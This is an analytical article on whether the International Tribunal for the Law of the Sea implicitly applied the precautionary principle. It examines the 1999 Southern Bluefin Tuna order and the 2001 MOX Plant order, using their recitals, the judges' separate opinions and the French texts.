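# "Prudence and caution" and the precautionary principle in the rulings of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea

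## Temporary orders, precaution and the disputed phrase

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, or the Tribunal) is a court in Hamburg that settles disputes between states over the use of the oceans. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) created it in 1982, and an annex to that treaty, the *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, contains its working rules. The states that have joined UNCLOS elect the Tribunal's 21 judges for nine-year terms. Besides final judgments, the Tribunal can issue provisional measures, binding temporary orders that hold until a court or arbitral tribunal decides the dispute.

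In July 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked ITLOS for a temporary order against Japan, which was running an experimental fishing programme on the severely depleted stock of southern bluefin tuna. One of the five measures they requested was that all three states "act consistently with the precautionary principle" until the dispute was over. That principle holds, roughly, that scientific uncertainty about serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Four weeks later, in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999), the judges limited the catches of all three states. They did not mention the precautionary principle in their own reasoning, but wrote that the three states "should in the circumstances act with prudence and caution" so that the stock would not suffer serious harm.

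Judges and scholars have disagreed ever since about whether the Tribunal applied the applicants' precautionary principle without naming it. In French, both the principle and the Tribunal's phrase use the word *précaution*. Australia asked for conformity with the *principe de précaution* in the French version of its request, and the registry's press release, *Le Tribunal prescrit des mesures conservatoires*, said the parties should act with *prudence et précaution*. But the English text of the order is authoritative, so the shared French word does little to resolve the disagreement.

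### How Article 290 works

A final ruling between states can take years, and by then the fish may be gone. Article 290 of UNCLOS deals with the interval. Under its first paragraph a court may prescribe whatever measures it considers appropriate for either of two purposes: protecting the parties' rights until the final decision, or keeping the marine environment from serious harm. It may act only if a party asks, and only after hearing both sides. It may change or revoke the measures once circumstances change. The parties must comply promptly. Ivan Shearer, whom Australia and New Zealand chose to sit as an extra judge in the tuna case, stressed this last point in the *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Shearer* (1999). ITLOS has the power to "prescribe" measures, Shearer noted, while the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, could only "indicate" them. (The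 ICJ ruled two years later, in the LaGrand case, that its own measures bind as well.)

A temporary order is easier to justify when its purpose is to protect the environment. Tullio Treves, a judge in the majority, noted in the *Separate Opinion of Judge Treves* (1999) that the ICJ looks for "irreparable" prejudice to a party's rights. "Serious harm" to the environment is a lower threshold, and the harm need not affect anything a party owns. Tuna are covered because the Tribunal treated the conservation of living resources as part of protecting the marine environment. Judge Laing, also in the majority, understood the order to mean that the Tribunal had decided not to make irreparability the test (*Separate Opinion of Judge Laing*). But Laing was wary of relying too much on the environmental ground, because scientists might disagree about the underlying question, and wanted the parties' rights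 to remain "the main engine" of such orders.

Before considering either purpose, a court must be satisfied that it has jurisdiction prima facie, meaning on a first look. Under UNCLOS, states may choose in advance among several courts, and if two opponents have not accepted the same one, their dispute goes to an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII of the treaty. Because that tribunal takes time to set up, Article 290(5) allows ITLOS to prescribe measures in the meantime if the parties cannot agree within two weeks on a court to hear the request, even though ITLOS will never decide the case itself. This happened in 1999 because none of the three states in the tuna dispute had chosen a court.

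ITLOS must then decide whether a tribunal that does not yet exist would have jurisdiction. In this case it asked only whether the relevant UNCLOS articles "appear to afford a basis" for jurisdiction. Despite this preliminary finding, the arbitrators concluded in 2000 that they had no jurisdiction, and they revoked the measures.

Paragraph 5 adds the condition that "the urgency of the situation so requires". Paragraph 1 does not mention urgency, although lawyers generally understand it to be necessary there too, as Nigel Bankes notes on the law blog ABlawg. Treves thought the express mention in paragraph 5 must add something, and found that it concerns timing. If the measures could wait for the arbitral tribunal without damage to the rights at stake, ITLOS should leave them to that tribunal. Treves also thought urgency had a second aspect, which he called qualitative, concerning the gravity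 of the threatened harm. Laing disagreed that this second aspect was a formal requirement, and saw the urgency in paragraph 5 as a procedural device to keep ITLOS from taking over the arbitrators' work.

In 2001 Ireland asked ITLOS to stop the United Kingdom from starting up the MOX Plant, a nuclear fuel factory on the Irish Sea. The Tribunal found that Ireland had not met the requirements of paragraph 5 and refused the measures it wanted. Thomas Mensah, who had presided over the tuna case, agreed in the *Separate Opinion of Judge Mensah* (2001). Judge Vukas would have refused measures in the tuna case as well, because he shared the concern for the stock but saw no urgency (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vukas*, 1999).

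This test is hard to apply when the science is disputed. In 1999 the Tribunal admitted that it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but still found urgency. Treves thought the stock was unlikely to collapse in the months before arbitration. He saw the urgency as a need to stop a long decline, each step of which added to the harm. Even so, he believed the case met the test only if the judges themselves took a precautionary approach to the evidence. Precaution can therefore serve in a temporary order as a standard for the fishing states, or as a way for the court to decide whether it has enough evidence to act. Recital 77, which contains the phrase "prudence and caution", is addressed to the fishing states.

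### The weight of a recital, an opinion and an order

The place of those words in the order matters as much as their meaning. An order of the Tribunal has numbered recitals, which give its reasons, and an operative part, which contains the measures. The judges vote on each measure separately. The duty of prompt compliance covers the measures prescribed, and "prudence and caution" is not among them. The phrase appears in recital 77, so Japan could not breach it in the same sense that it could breach its catch limit.

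The applicants asked the Tribunal to make the precautionary principle a measure with the same force as a catch limit. Their other four requests all have some counterpart in the operative part, though in places much altered, but this one has none. The operative part says that the three states "shall" keep to their catch limits, but that they "should" try to reach agreement with other countries that fish for the tuna. Laing doubted that a measure in such soft terms would do much good.

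A recital has some value, because lawyers in later cases read a court's reasons to find out what rule it believed it was applying. Those reasons are only persuasive, since under the Statute a decision binds only the parties, and only in that dispute.

Separate and dissenting opinions have even less formal standing, and they bind no one. Where the judges are not unanimous, the Statute entitles any of them to publish an opinion, which is called separate if the judge voted with the majority and dissenting if the judge voted against. Twenty-two judges sat in the tuna case, counting Shearer, so a remark by Laing or Treves is weaker evidence of the other twenty-one judges' views than of his own. People still rely heavily on these opinions because the Tribunal explained so little. Shearer wrote that the Tribunal had worked under "extreme time pressure".

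An advisory opinion, unlike a temporary order, involves no opposing parties. It answers a legal question from a body with the right to ask it, and it binds no one. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, made up of eleven of the Tribunal's judges, can give such opinions. On a general point of law, an advisory opinion may still carry more authority than a recital in a binding order, because the judges are trying to say what the law is. When they give a temporary order, they are trying to keep a situation from getting worse for some months, and they have good reason to say no more about the law than they must.

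### How strong a principle

The words the applicants wanted have no universal definition, according to *The Precautionary Principle/Approach and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on the oceans. Most versions involve acting on a threat of environmental harm despite scientific uncertainty about it, but they differ over how firmly that uncertainty should lead to action.

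The mildest and most widely accepted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where grave or lasting damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective steps that would protect the environment. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities". Principle 15 therefore rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but a government that does nothing because action costs too much does not violate it. It also does not specify which measure to take, and the Declaration is not a treaty. The Convention on Biological Diversity is a treaty and contains a similar formula, as its page *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* shows, but the formula is in the preamble and uses "should" instead of "shall".

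In a stronger version of the principle, uncertainty creates a duty to act. Australia and New Zealand argued for something like this. In a passage Laing quotes, they said that states "must" apply the principle when making decisions that threaten serious or irreversible damage, and that it "requires caution and vigilance". The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a 1995 treaty on fish that cross between national waters and the high seas, also comes close. States that join it must apply a precautionary approach, and they may not use inadequate information as a reason for postponing or "failing to take" conservation measures.

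The most demanding version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. Rüdiger Wolfrum, Vice-President of the Tribunal in the tuna case, described it two years later in the MOX Plant case, in the *Separate Opinion of Judge Wolfrum* (2001). Under this version, he wrote, a state that wants to start or continue an activity has to prove that the activity "will not result in any harm", and its opponent need not prove that it will.

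Suppose a state proposes a lower tuna quota and scientists are split. Under Principle 15, the fishing state cannot object merely that the science is unsettled. If uncertainty creates a duty, that state must take some protective step. If the burden of proof has shifted to the fishing state, it must stop fishing until it can show that the fishing is harmless, which it could never do for most fish stocks.

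Sources disagree about whether the precautionary principle normally reverses the burden of proof. Wolfrum thought this was the only consequence of the principle that was generally agreed. The Cambridge chapter treats effects on proof as the strongest form of the principle and permission to take measures as the weakest. The wording of Principle 15 favours the chapter, since it contains nothing about who must prove what. But if enough judges in 1999 shared Wolfrum's view, naming the principle would have committed the Tribunal to its most demanding form.

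### "Principle", "approach" and custom

The preference for "precautionary approach" over "precautionary principle" reflects some of the same worry. Shearer, drawing on the legal scholar Francisco Orrego Vicuña, explained that uncertainty is normal in fisheries, so applying the principle straightforwardly would halt all fishing. An "approach" sounds like something one can apply by degrees. Laing liked the word because it was flexible and avoided premature pronouncements about what the law ought to be.

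The choice between "approach" and "principle" may not matter much. According to the Cambridge chapter, the terms are interchangeable, with no significant legal difference between them. The treaties support this to some extent. The Fish Stocks Agreement uses the softer term, "approach", but still requires its parties to apply it. Whether a state is bound, and what it must do, depends on the rest of the sentence and the kind of document it appears in.

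A state that has joined no treaty with a precautionary duty has such a duty only if customary international law imposes one. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and it binds them without a signature. Under Article 293 of UNCLOS, a tribunal applies the treaty together with other compatible rules of international law, so a customary rule of precaution would bind such a state in a case before the Tribunal even though UNCLOS does not mention the principle.

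In 1999, Australia, Japan and New Zealand had all signed the Fish Stocks Agreement, but none had ratified it and it was not yet in force. Japan denied that the precautionary principle was a rule of general international law. If the Tribunal had held that it was, the order would still have bound only those three states, but every government would have had to take the finding into account.

None of the judges who discussed the point at length was ready to say that customary international law recognised the precautionary principle. Laing could not determine whether it did from the material before the Tribunal. He observed that treaties worded the principle in too many ways and that no authoritative court decision clearly supported it. Treves understood why his colleagues would not take a position. In 2001, Wolfrum still called the question "a matter of discussion".

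### Three ways to read the phrase

A Japanese law review article on the Tribunal's temporary orders, *国際海洋法裁判所の暫定措置命令における予防概念の意義（１）*, records that some writers cite the orders to show that the status of precaution remains unclear, while others cite them as evidence that it is already customary international law.

Laing and, more guardedly, Shearer support the reading that the Tribunal applied a precautionary approach in 1999 without naming it. Others conclude from Wolfrum's remark that the Tribunal "did not speak of" the principle or the approach that it deliberately declined to endorse a contested rule. Treves considers caution inherent in temporary orders and thinks a court can exercise it without deciding whether any precautionary rule binds states.

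## The view that the Tribunal applied precaution without naming it

On this view, the best evidence is the order itself. The Tribunal limited catches to protect a badly depleted stock while admitting that it could not settle the scientific questions, which is roughly what a precautionary approach requires. The argument therefore depends on what the three states requested, what the judges ordered, and the reasons the judges gave.

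### A quota nobody could change

Southern bluefin tuna migrate between national waters and the high seas, and UNCLOS obliges the states that fish for them to cooperate in conserving them. In 1989 Australia, Japan and New Zealand informally agreed to limit their combined catch to 11,750 tonnes a year, with 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. In 1993 they signed a treaty that set up a commission to manage the stock, but the commission could change the quota only by unanimous agreement. Japan argued that the stock was recovering and could bear a higher quota. Australia and New Zealand saw no recovery and refused to raise it. According to Shearer, the resulting stalemate kept the 1989 figures in place for a decade.

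Japan then turned to experimental fishing, meaning extra catches intended to produce better data on the stock. Serdy, a legal scholar, writes that Japan first tried to persuade Australia and New Zealand to take part in a joint programme. They thought the proposal fell short of standards the three countries had agreed earlier, so Japan went ahead alone and fished above its allocation in 1998 and 1999.

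Australia and New Zealand began arbitration on 15 July 1999 and applied to ITLOS on 30 July. They wanted Japan to stop the experimental fishing at once and to keep to its allocation minus its experimental catch in the two years. They also wanted all three states to avoid aggravating the dispute or prejudicing the arbitrators' eventual decision. Their remaining request, on the precautionary principle, also applied to all three states. In their claim to the arbitrators, they argued that the principle "must direct any party" in applying the fishing articles of UNCLOS. So they used it mainly to interpret duties that Japan had already accepted by joining the treaty.

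Japan replied that the dispute was scientific rather than legal, and that any legal dispute arose under the 1993 treaty, not UNCLOS. It also denied that there was any urgency, arguing that the evidence showed the programme posed no further threat to the stock and that the programme was needed to estimate more reliably whether the stock could recover. If the Tribunal did order something, Japan wanted it to send the parties back to negotiations for six months and then refer any remaining disagreements to a panel of independent scientists. Both sides could thus present themselves as responding sensibly to uncertainty, since Japan wanted to fish in order to learn more and its opponents wanted it to fish less until more was known.

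The Tribunal answered the main objection in a single recital, holding that the differences "also concern points of law" without denying that they were scientific as well. During three days of hearings, the applicants called an expert, John Beddington of Imperial College London, and Japan's advocate cross-examined him. Laing later listed the questions on which eminent scientists held "diametrically opposed" opinions. These questions included the future size of the breeding stock, the number of young fish joining it, and the design of Japan's experiments.

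### Recitals 70 to 81

ITLOS's order of 27 August 1999 in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* contains little more than a page of reasoning about the fish. Australia, New Zealand and Japan all accepted that the stock was severely depleted and at its lowest level in history, and that this was "a cause for serious biological concern". They disagreed about whether the stock had begun to improve and how Japan's extra, experimental fishing would affect it. Australia and New Zealand maintained that the experimental catch could endanger the stock's existence. The Tribunal recorded their claim and Japan's without choosing between them. It also noted that commercial fishing would continue, and that catches by countries outside the 1993 treaty had grown considerably since 1996.

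In recital 77, which follows directly, the Tribunal called for prudence and caution to ensure "effective conservation measures". It then urged the parties to cooperate with other fishing countries before turning to the science. In recital 79 it noted "scientific uncertainty regarding measures to be taken to conserve the stock" and a disagreement over whether existing measures had improved matters. In recital 80 it conceded that it could not conclusively assess the evidence, but found that measures were urgent to preserve the parties' rights and "to avert further deterioration" of the stock.

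In recitals 77, 79 and 80, the Tribunal follows the pattern of the precautionary principle by identifying a threat, acknowledging uncertainty and deciding to act anyway.

The Tribunal's reasoning fits the precautionary principle less closely than it first appears, though. The uncertainty in recital 79 was about how to conserve the stock and about its recent trend, while nobody doubted that the stock was in danger. Acting in that situation takes less precaution than acting when the danger itself is in doubt.

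The Cambridge chapter on UNCLOS, from the book that Platjouw and Pozdnakova edited, quotes the Tribunal's admission that it could not assess the evidence and joins it to the words "prudence and caution" as if they formed one sentence. In the Tribunal's order, the admission comes three recitals after those words and leads to the finding of urgency. The Tribunal never wrote that the parties should be cautious because the science was uncertain, although it is reasonable to connect the two passages, since they belong to the same short chain of reasoning.

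Kwiatkowska (2000), in *Southern Bluefin Tuna (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)*, a note on the case in an American law journal, reports Judge Warioba's objection that the Tribunal was not entitled to prescribe annual catches because the evidence was inconclusive. Eighteen judges voted to prescribe them anyway. They refused to treat uncertainty as a reason for holding back, which is the core of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, but the vote alone does not show that they had the principle in mind.

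### What the Tribunal ordered

The operative part contains six measures, all addressed to the three states together.

| Measure | Verb | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Take no action that might aggravate or extend the disputes | shall | 20 to 2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
| (b) Take no action that might prejudice the carrying out of the arbitrators' decision | shall | 20 to 2 | Vukas, Eiriksson |
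| (c) Keep annual catches within 5,265 tonnes (Australia), 6,065 tonnes (Japan) and 420 tonnes (New Zealand), unless the three agree otherwise | shall | 18 to 4 | Zhao, Yamamoto, Vukas, Warioba |
| (d) Make no experimental catches, unless the other parties agree or the catch counts against the national limit | shall | 20 to 2 | Yamamoto, Vukas |
| (e) Resume negotiations on conserving and managing the stock | should | 21 to 1 | Vukas |
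| (f) Make further efforts to reach agreement with others who fish for the tuna | should | 20 to 2 | Vukas, Warioba |

Judge Vukas, who saw no urgency, voted against all six measures. Measures (c) and (d) had the main practical effect. Japan could continue experimental fishing, but unless the other parties agreed, the experimental catch had to count against its annual allocation of 6,065 tonnes. The Tribunal also told the parties to take account of the 1999 experimental catch when they calculated their catches for 1999 and 2000. Australia and New Zealand had wanted the 1998 experimental catch deducted from Japan's allocation as well, but the Tribunal did not order that.

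The Tribunal also did not order Japan to stop the current programme at once. Japan had argued that an interruption would spoil the data, and Laing treated the omission as a concession to the convenience of the parties. The omission made little difference to the applicants, because Japan had promised to end that year's programme by 31 August, four days after the order. The greater concern was the further programmes Japan had planned for 2000 and 2001, about which it had made no commitment.

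The Tribunal confined "prudence and caution" to recital 77, and Kwiatkowska took the verb "should" there as a sign that it regarded the precautionary approach as nonbinding. This partly supports the view that the Tribunal applied precaution implicitly, since she assumed that recital 77 is about the precautionary approach and disputed only its legal force.

The verb "should" is weak evidence, however, because it is common in the recitals and can precede a binding command. In recital 81 the Tribunal wrote that experimental catches "should not" push the total above the agreed levels, and in the operative part it repeated that limit with "shall". The contrast between the two verbs is stronger evidence within the operative part, where the Tribunal presumably chose each verb deliberately.

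Defenders of the implicit reading can also argue that the operative part does apply precaution, through its catch limits. In recital 77 the Tribunal calls for effective conservation measures, and catch limits are conservation measures. On this reading, the Tribunal replaced a vague request to follow a principle with exact tonnages, which are easier to enforce. But the Tribunal did not make this connection itself. The recital closest in wording to the catch limits is recital 81, which refers to the levels the parties had last set and does not mention caution.

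### Laing's argument

Laing made the fullest case that the Tribunal applied precaution implicitly. He thought the order's recitals on the state of the stock, the disputed science and the need for prudence and caution were "pregnant with meaning". In his view, they stated the Tribunal's conclusion that measures were necessary even though it could not conclusively assess the evidence.

To explain that meaning, Laing described the background of the principle. He observed that it had spread rapidly through international instruments. Critics accepted it more readily than before, he added, but objected more often to its vagueness, its cost and the subjectivity of the values it involved.

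Laing could not confirm that customary law contained the principle, so he relied on UNCLOS. He wrote that it "cannot be denied" that the treaty adopts a precautionary approach. He pointed to the preamble, which includes the conservation of living resources among the treaty's aims, and to the articles on fishing, many of which the parties were arguing about. Article 119, on the high seas, requires states to consider species that depend on the ones they catch, and to keep those species above levels at which their reproduction "may become seriously threatened". Laing also relied on the environmental purpose of Article 290.

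From this he concluded that the Tribunal had evidently adopted the precautionary approach for provisional measures in a case of this kind. He found support in the Fish Stocks Agreement and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct for fisheries. He thought it mattered little that the agreement was not yet in force and that the code was voluntary. He also cited a 1974 judgment on fishing off Iceland, in which the International Court of Justice held that states must keep fish stocks under review and examine together what conservation requires.

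The step from conservation to precaution is the weakest part of this argument. A treaty can oblige states to conserve fish without telling them what to do when scientists disagree about whether the fish are recovering. Article 119 comes nearest to doing so by telling states to rely on the best scientific evidence available, and some scholars cited in the Cambridge chapter infer from "available" that states must act on incomplete evidence. But the chapter finds that few people have argued for a precautionary duty in the fishing articles. It also points out that the negotiators finished UNCLOS a decade before the Rio conference, before any general debate about what the principle required. It further objects that Article 290 permits courts to prescribe measures but does not oblige them to.

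Laing's conclusion, however, is narrower than his argument about UNCLOS and does not depend on it. He claimed only that the Tribunal had taken a precautionary approach when it gave temporary relief, not that it had found a precautionary duty binding Japan in all its fishing. The judges did act before the science was settled, which is enough to support his claim. Recital 77 fits the claim less well, because it concerns the parties' conduct, not the Tribunal's. Treves also thought the recital hinted at a precautionary approach, but he regretted that the Tribunal had not openly applied one to its own assessment of urgency.

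Laing took part in the deliberations, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but no other judge signed his opinion. Six other judges, including Vice-President Wolfrum, issued a short joint statement instead. In *Joint Declaration*, Wolfrum, Caminos and colleagues (1999) wrote that they "fully share" the views in recitals 71, 77 and 80, the passages that Laing found so significant. They went on to discuss the poor state of the fish stock and the failure of cooperation, but did not mention precaution.

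### Shearer and later supporters

Shearer reached a similar conclusion with much less argument. He wrote that the Tribunal had not found it necessary to discuss the precautionary principle or approach, but he believed that its measures were "rightly based upon considerations deriving from a precautionary approach". Like Laing, he relied on the Fish Stocks Agreement, which he considered an important set of widely accepted standards even before it bound the three states.

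Shearer's wording leaves open whether the Tribunal adopted the precautionary approach as law, since a court can base measures on considerations that derive from an approach without adopting it. He also doubted that the principle could by itself be a mandate for action. He wanted a tougher order, which would have found Japan prima facie in breach of its obligations and told Japan alone to suspend its programme. He based this on the proven fact that Japan had fished above its quota without the others' consent, not on precaution. He complained that the Tribunal had behaved "less as a court of law and more as an agency of diplomacy".

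Several later writers accepted the implicit reading or something close to it. Schiffman (2005), in *The Precautionary Approach at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, called the cases a rare judicial pronouncement on applying the precautionary principle to marine conservation. He credited the order with "reasoned judicial guidance" on precaution, and thought the opinions of Laing, Treves and Shearer helped define what a precautionary approach means in a fisheries dispute. His view of the opinions is easier to accept than his view of the order, because the order's result is consistent with precaution but nearly all the reasoning about precaution is in the separate opinions.

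The Cambridge chapter supports the implicit reading more cautiously. It says the Tribunal "hinted broadly" that UNCLOS requires precaution. It also sees in the tuna order an early form of due diligence, the duty to make proper efforts to prevent harm, which the Seabed Disputes Chamber connected with precaution in 2011. Yet it doubts that a request for provisional measures is the right occasion for applying the principle at all. A hint in a temporary order may show where the judges were heading, but such an order gives them little opportunity to work out a rule.

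The plainest endorsement of this view came from a president of the Tribunal. In *Statement by H.E. Judge Vladimir Golitsyn*, Golitsyn (2014) told the UN General Assembly in December 2014 that the Tribunal had consistently highlighted states' obligation to act with "prudence and caution" where the marine environment was at stake. He said this "in fact is equivalent to acting by applying a precautionary approach". He cited the tuna order, the MOX Plant order and a 2003 order about land reclamation by Singapore.

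Golitsyn's statement shows how the Tribunal's president presented its record to governments. It is weaker evidence of what the judges meant in 1999, because he was not among the twenty-two who decided the case and was speaking fifteen years later. He also called acting with prudence and caution an "obligation", but a recital that uses "should" cannot establish one. And he equated the phrase with the precautionary approach, whereas the applicants had asked for the precautionary principle. Someone who thinks those terms differ could accept his sentence and still deny that the applicants got what they wanted.

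### The argument from the French text

Another argument for implicit precaution is that the French version of the Tribunal's phrase uses the word *précaution*, which is also in the French name of the principle. In the tuna case, this argument is weaker because the English text is authoritative. That limit does not apply to the 2001 MOX Plant order, because the Tribunal made its French and English texts equally authoritative.

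The French wording of ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001) is also more forceful. Recital 84 says that "la prudence et la précaution exigent" that Ireland and the United Kingdom cooperate by exchanging information about the plant's risks. The verb means "demand" or "require", whereas the tuna order used only "should". The judges then unanimously ordered the two states to cooperate. A French-speaking lawyer could fairly say that the Tribunal, in an authoritative text, gave *précaution* as its reason for a binding measure.

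But the same order uses the principle's full name, "principe de précaution", in recitals 71 and 75, where the Tribunal summarised the arguments of Ireland and the United Kingdom. The word *principe* is missing from the Tribunal's own reasoning a few recitals later. ITLOS's *Thon à nageoire bleue* (1999), the French version of the tuna order, shows the same contrast between the applicants' request and recital 77. French readers therefore face much the same puzzle as English readers, because the parties invoked a named principle and the judges did not do so in their own reasoning.

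Ordinary translation can also explain the shared word. *Prudence* is already the usual French word for caution, so a translator of "prudence and caution" needs a second noun, and *précaution* is an obvious choice. Treves's opinion in the tuna case supports this explanation. In English, he wrote that the Tribunal must assess urgency "in the light of prudence and caution", and then added that this approach "may be called precautionary". The French version translates the first phrase as "la prudence et la précaution", which makes his next remark almost a tautology, because he is then proposing to call *précaution* an approach *de précaution*. The translator evidently used *précaution* to mean ordinary caution, before Treves had given that caution its legal label.

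The 2001 phrase repeats wording from the 1999 translation, so it is hard to read as a new decision to name precaution. The French text makes it more plausible that the judges, especially those who worked in French, closely associated caution with precaution, but it does not show that they were applying the precautionary principle.

### Did the order only preserve the agreed quotas?

A rival explanation does not rely on precaution. Three states had agreed on catch limits, one of them exceeded its limit without the others' consent, and the Tribunal required all three to keep to the agreement until the arbitrators could decide.

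Much of the order fits this account. The tonnages are those of 1989, so the judges did not need a fisheries model to find them. Recital 80 mentions the rights of the parties before the state of the stock. There was also precedent for a catch limit. Kwiatkowska notes that Australia's counsel, in arguing for a specified annual catch, relied on two temporary orders that the International Court of Justice made in 1972 in its cases about fishing off Iceland. Those orders are twenty years older than the Rio Declaration, so a court evidently did not need the precautionary principle to cap a catch.

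The words "unless they agree otherwise" in measure (c) also suggest that the catch limit served to protect the parties' rights, which they could give up by agreement, more than to protect the tuna stock from all three governments. The governments could have agreed the next month to double their quotas without violating the limit, whatever the effect on the stock.

The Tribunal did not cut the quotas, which also seems to support the rival explanation, but even a thoroughly precautionary Tribunal may have lacked the power to cut them. Wolfrum and colleagues believed that an immediate reduction in catches by everyone in the fishery would help the stock recover, and a court worried mainly about the fish might have ordered one. However, neither side had asked for a cut, and Shearer concluded that UNCLOS gave the Tribunal no power to go so far beyond the parties' requests as to close the fishery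 or halve the total catch on its own initiative.

Shearer also observed that Australia and New Zealand regarded the existing total as both the status quo and a precautionary limit. They had refused to raise it because they did not trust the evidence of recovery. An order that preserved the quota kept that limit in place, whether or not the judges shared their reasons. The tonnages therefore cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, since both lead to the same numbers.

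Laing's remark that the preservation of rights must remain "the main engine" of such orders is, in context, about which half of Article 290 should supply the power to act. It does not concede the rival account, because a court can base its power on the parties' rights and still take a precautionary approach to the evidence that those rights are in danger. The rights in this case were also hard to separate from the fish themselves. Australia and New Zealand claimed a right to Japan's cooperation in conserving the tuna, and Treves pointed out that the rights at issue concerned the conservation of "that very stock".

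The rival explanation is hardest to reconcile with recital 80. If Japan's only fault was to exceed an agreed quota, the Tribunal could have enforced the quota without taking a view on the condition of the stock. Instead, it said that measures were urgently needed "to avert further deterioration". The parties disputed whether the stock was still deteriorating, and Japan maintained that it was recovering. The Tribunal admitted in the same recital that it could not conclusively assess the evidence, but still acted on the possibility that Japan was wrong. This is the best support in the order for Laing's view, though it is better evidence of how the judges dealt with scientific doubt than of any precautionary rule they thought Japan had to obey.

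## The view that the Tribunal deliberately withheld endorsement

Two years after the tuna order, the Tribunal again faced disputed science, but this time it let the disputed activity go ahead. Ireland asked it to stop the United Kingdom from opening the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory, and explicitly invoked the precautionary principle. The United Kingdom replied that the principle did not apply, and the judges did not settle the point. The case is the best evidence for the view that the Tribunal deliberately avoided endorsing the principle in 1999, because a court that had implicitly adopted it would have had an obvious occasion to use it here.

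### A finished factory with a start date

The factory stands at Sellafield, a nuclear site on the English coast of the Irish Sea. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), a British state-owned company, built it to make mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. BNFL finished construction in 1998 at a cost of over £300 million, according to a speaker in an Irish Senate debate (Oireachtas, 2001). Ministers did not approve the plant's operation until 3 October 2001, after five public consultations and a 1999 scandal over false data on MOX fuel for Japan.

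Ireland began arbitration on 25 October and applied to ITLOS on 9 November. BNFL planned to open a can of plutonium inside the plant on about 20 December so it could start feeding the material into the process. In its request to the Tribunal, Ireland (2001) wrote that the company had announced "irreversible steps". In the milder passage that Ireland quoted from BNFL's letter, the company warned that reversing the start-up would become much more costly and complex once the can was open.

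Ireland complained partly about pollution and partly about secrecy. Its Attorney General, Michael McDowell, told the judges that the Irish Sea was among the most radioactively polluted in the world, mainly because of Sellafield (ITLOS, *Minutes of Public Sittings*, 2001). The plant would add new discharges. McDowell also complained that the United Kingdom would not tell Ireland how long the plant would run or how many shipments it would involve. The only environmental statement dated from 1993. Ireland asked the Tribunal to suspend the plant's authorisation and stop all related movements of radioactive material through British waters. It also asked more generally that the United Kingdom do nothing to aggravate the dispute or prejudice the arbitrators' decision.

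### Precaution in the pleadings

Ireland argued that the precautionary principle was customary international law and bound both states. It wanted the judges to use the principle in interpreting every article of UNCLOS that Ireland relied on, including the requirement of urgency in Article 290(5). It also argued that the principle obliged the United Kingdom to show that the plant would do no harm.

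In its request, Ireland quoted "prudence and caution" from the Tribunal's 1999 tuna order and argued that these requirements were "even more relevant" to radioactive discharges, which are irreversible. The next paragraph of the request began with "precaution, prudence and caution" as if they were a single idea. Ireland thus assumed that the Tribunal had already applied precaution in the tuna order.

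In ITLOS's transcript of 19 November 2001, Philippe Sands, one of Ireland's advocates, called prudence and caution "common sense requirements" for dealing with very hazardous substances, and argued that they weighed decisively in favour of an order. This argument was easier for the Tribunal to accept because it did not require a ruling on customary law. Sands also remarked that the United Kingdom had not disputed the precautionary principle's customary status. If so, the point was less contentious than in 1999, when Japan had denied that status outright. But a court need not adopt a legal rule merely because one party asserts it and the other does not dispute it, particularly when the rule would bind every other state as well.

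The written response of the United Kingdom (2001) concentrated on urgency, the weakness of Ireland's case and the burden of evidence. It maintained that Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm and that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small". On the second day of the hearing, the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, quoted a finding by Britain's Environment Agency that the radiation dose from the plant's discharges was less than a millionth of the natural background dose (ITLOS, *The Mox Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, 2001). The British argument against precaution was therefore mostly factual. Even the mild version in the Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and the United Kingdom denied that there was one.

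### The order of 3 December 2001

ITLOS issued its order 24 days after Ireland's request. It found, on a first look, that the arbitrators would have jurisdiction. It defined the situation as urgent if harmful or prejudicial action was likely to occur before the arbitral tribunal existed. It recorded British assurances that the plant's start-up would cause no additional sea transports and that no MOX fuel would leave the plant before October 2002. These assurances removed much of the reason for Ireland's request about shipments.

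In recital 81, the Tribunal rejected the request to stop the plant because it did not find that urgency required the measures Ireland wanted "in the short period before the constitution" of the arbitral tribunal. BNFL intended to start the plant in seventeen days, so the judges presumably doubted that the first weeks of operation would do serious harm or damage Ireland's rights beyond repair. But they did not explain their finding, and they did not rule on whether the plant was safe.

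But in recital 82 the Tribunal described the duty to cooperate as "a fundamental principle" in preventing marine pollution, both under UNCLOS and in general international law. In recital 84 it wrote that "prudence and caution require" Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the MOX plant's risks and devise ways of dealing with them. The operative part, adopted unanimously, made this binding. The two states had to begin consultations "forthwith", share further information on the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution as appropriate. Both had to report to the Tribunal by 17 December.

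In recital 82 of its temporary order, the Tribunal identified cooperation as a fundamental principle of general international law, the standing that Ireland had claimed for precaution. This makes it harder to explain the Tribunal's silence on precaution by the order's modest purpose. The contrast suggests that the silence was deliberate, though not necessarily hostile to the principle. UNCLOS contains express articles on cooperation but does not mention the precautionary principle.

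The order also makes it harder to associate "prudence and caution" with restraint, as was natural in 1999, when the phrase came shortly before strict catch limits. In 2001 the Tribunal used the same words in requiring two governments to talk while the plant opened on schedule. If the phrase was another name for the precautionary principle, the principle required far less than Ireland had argued.

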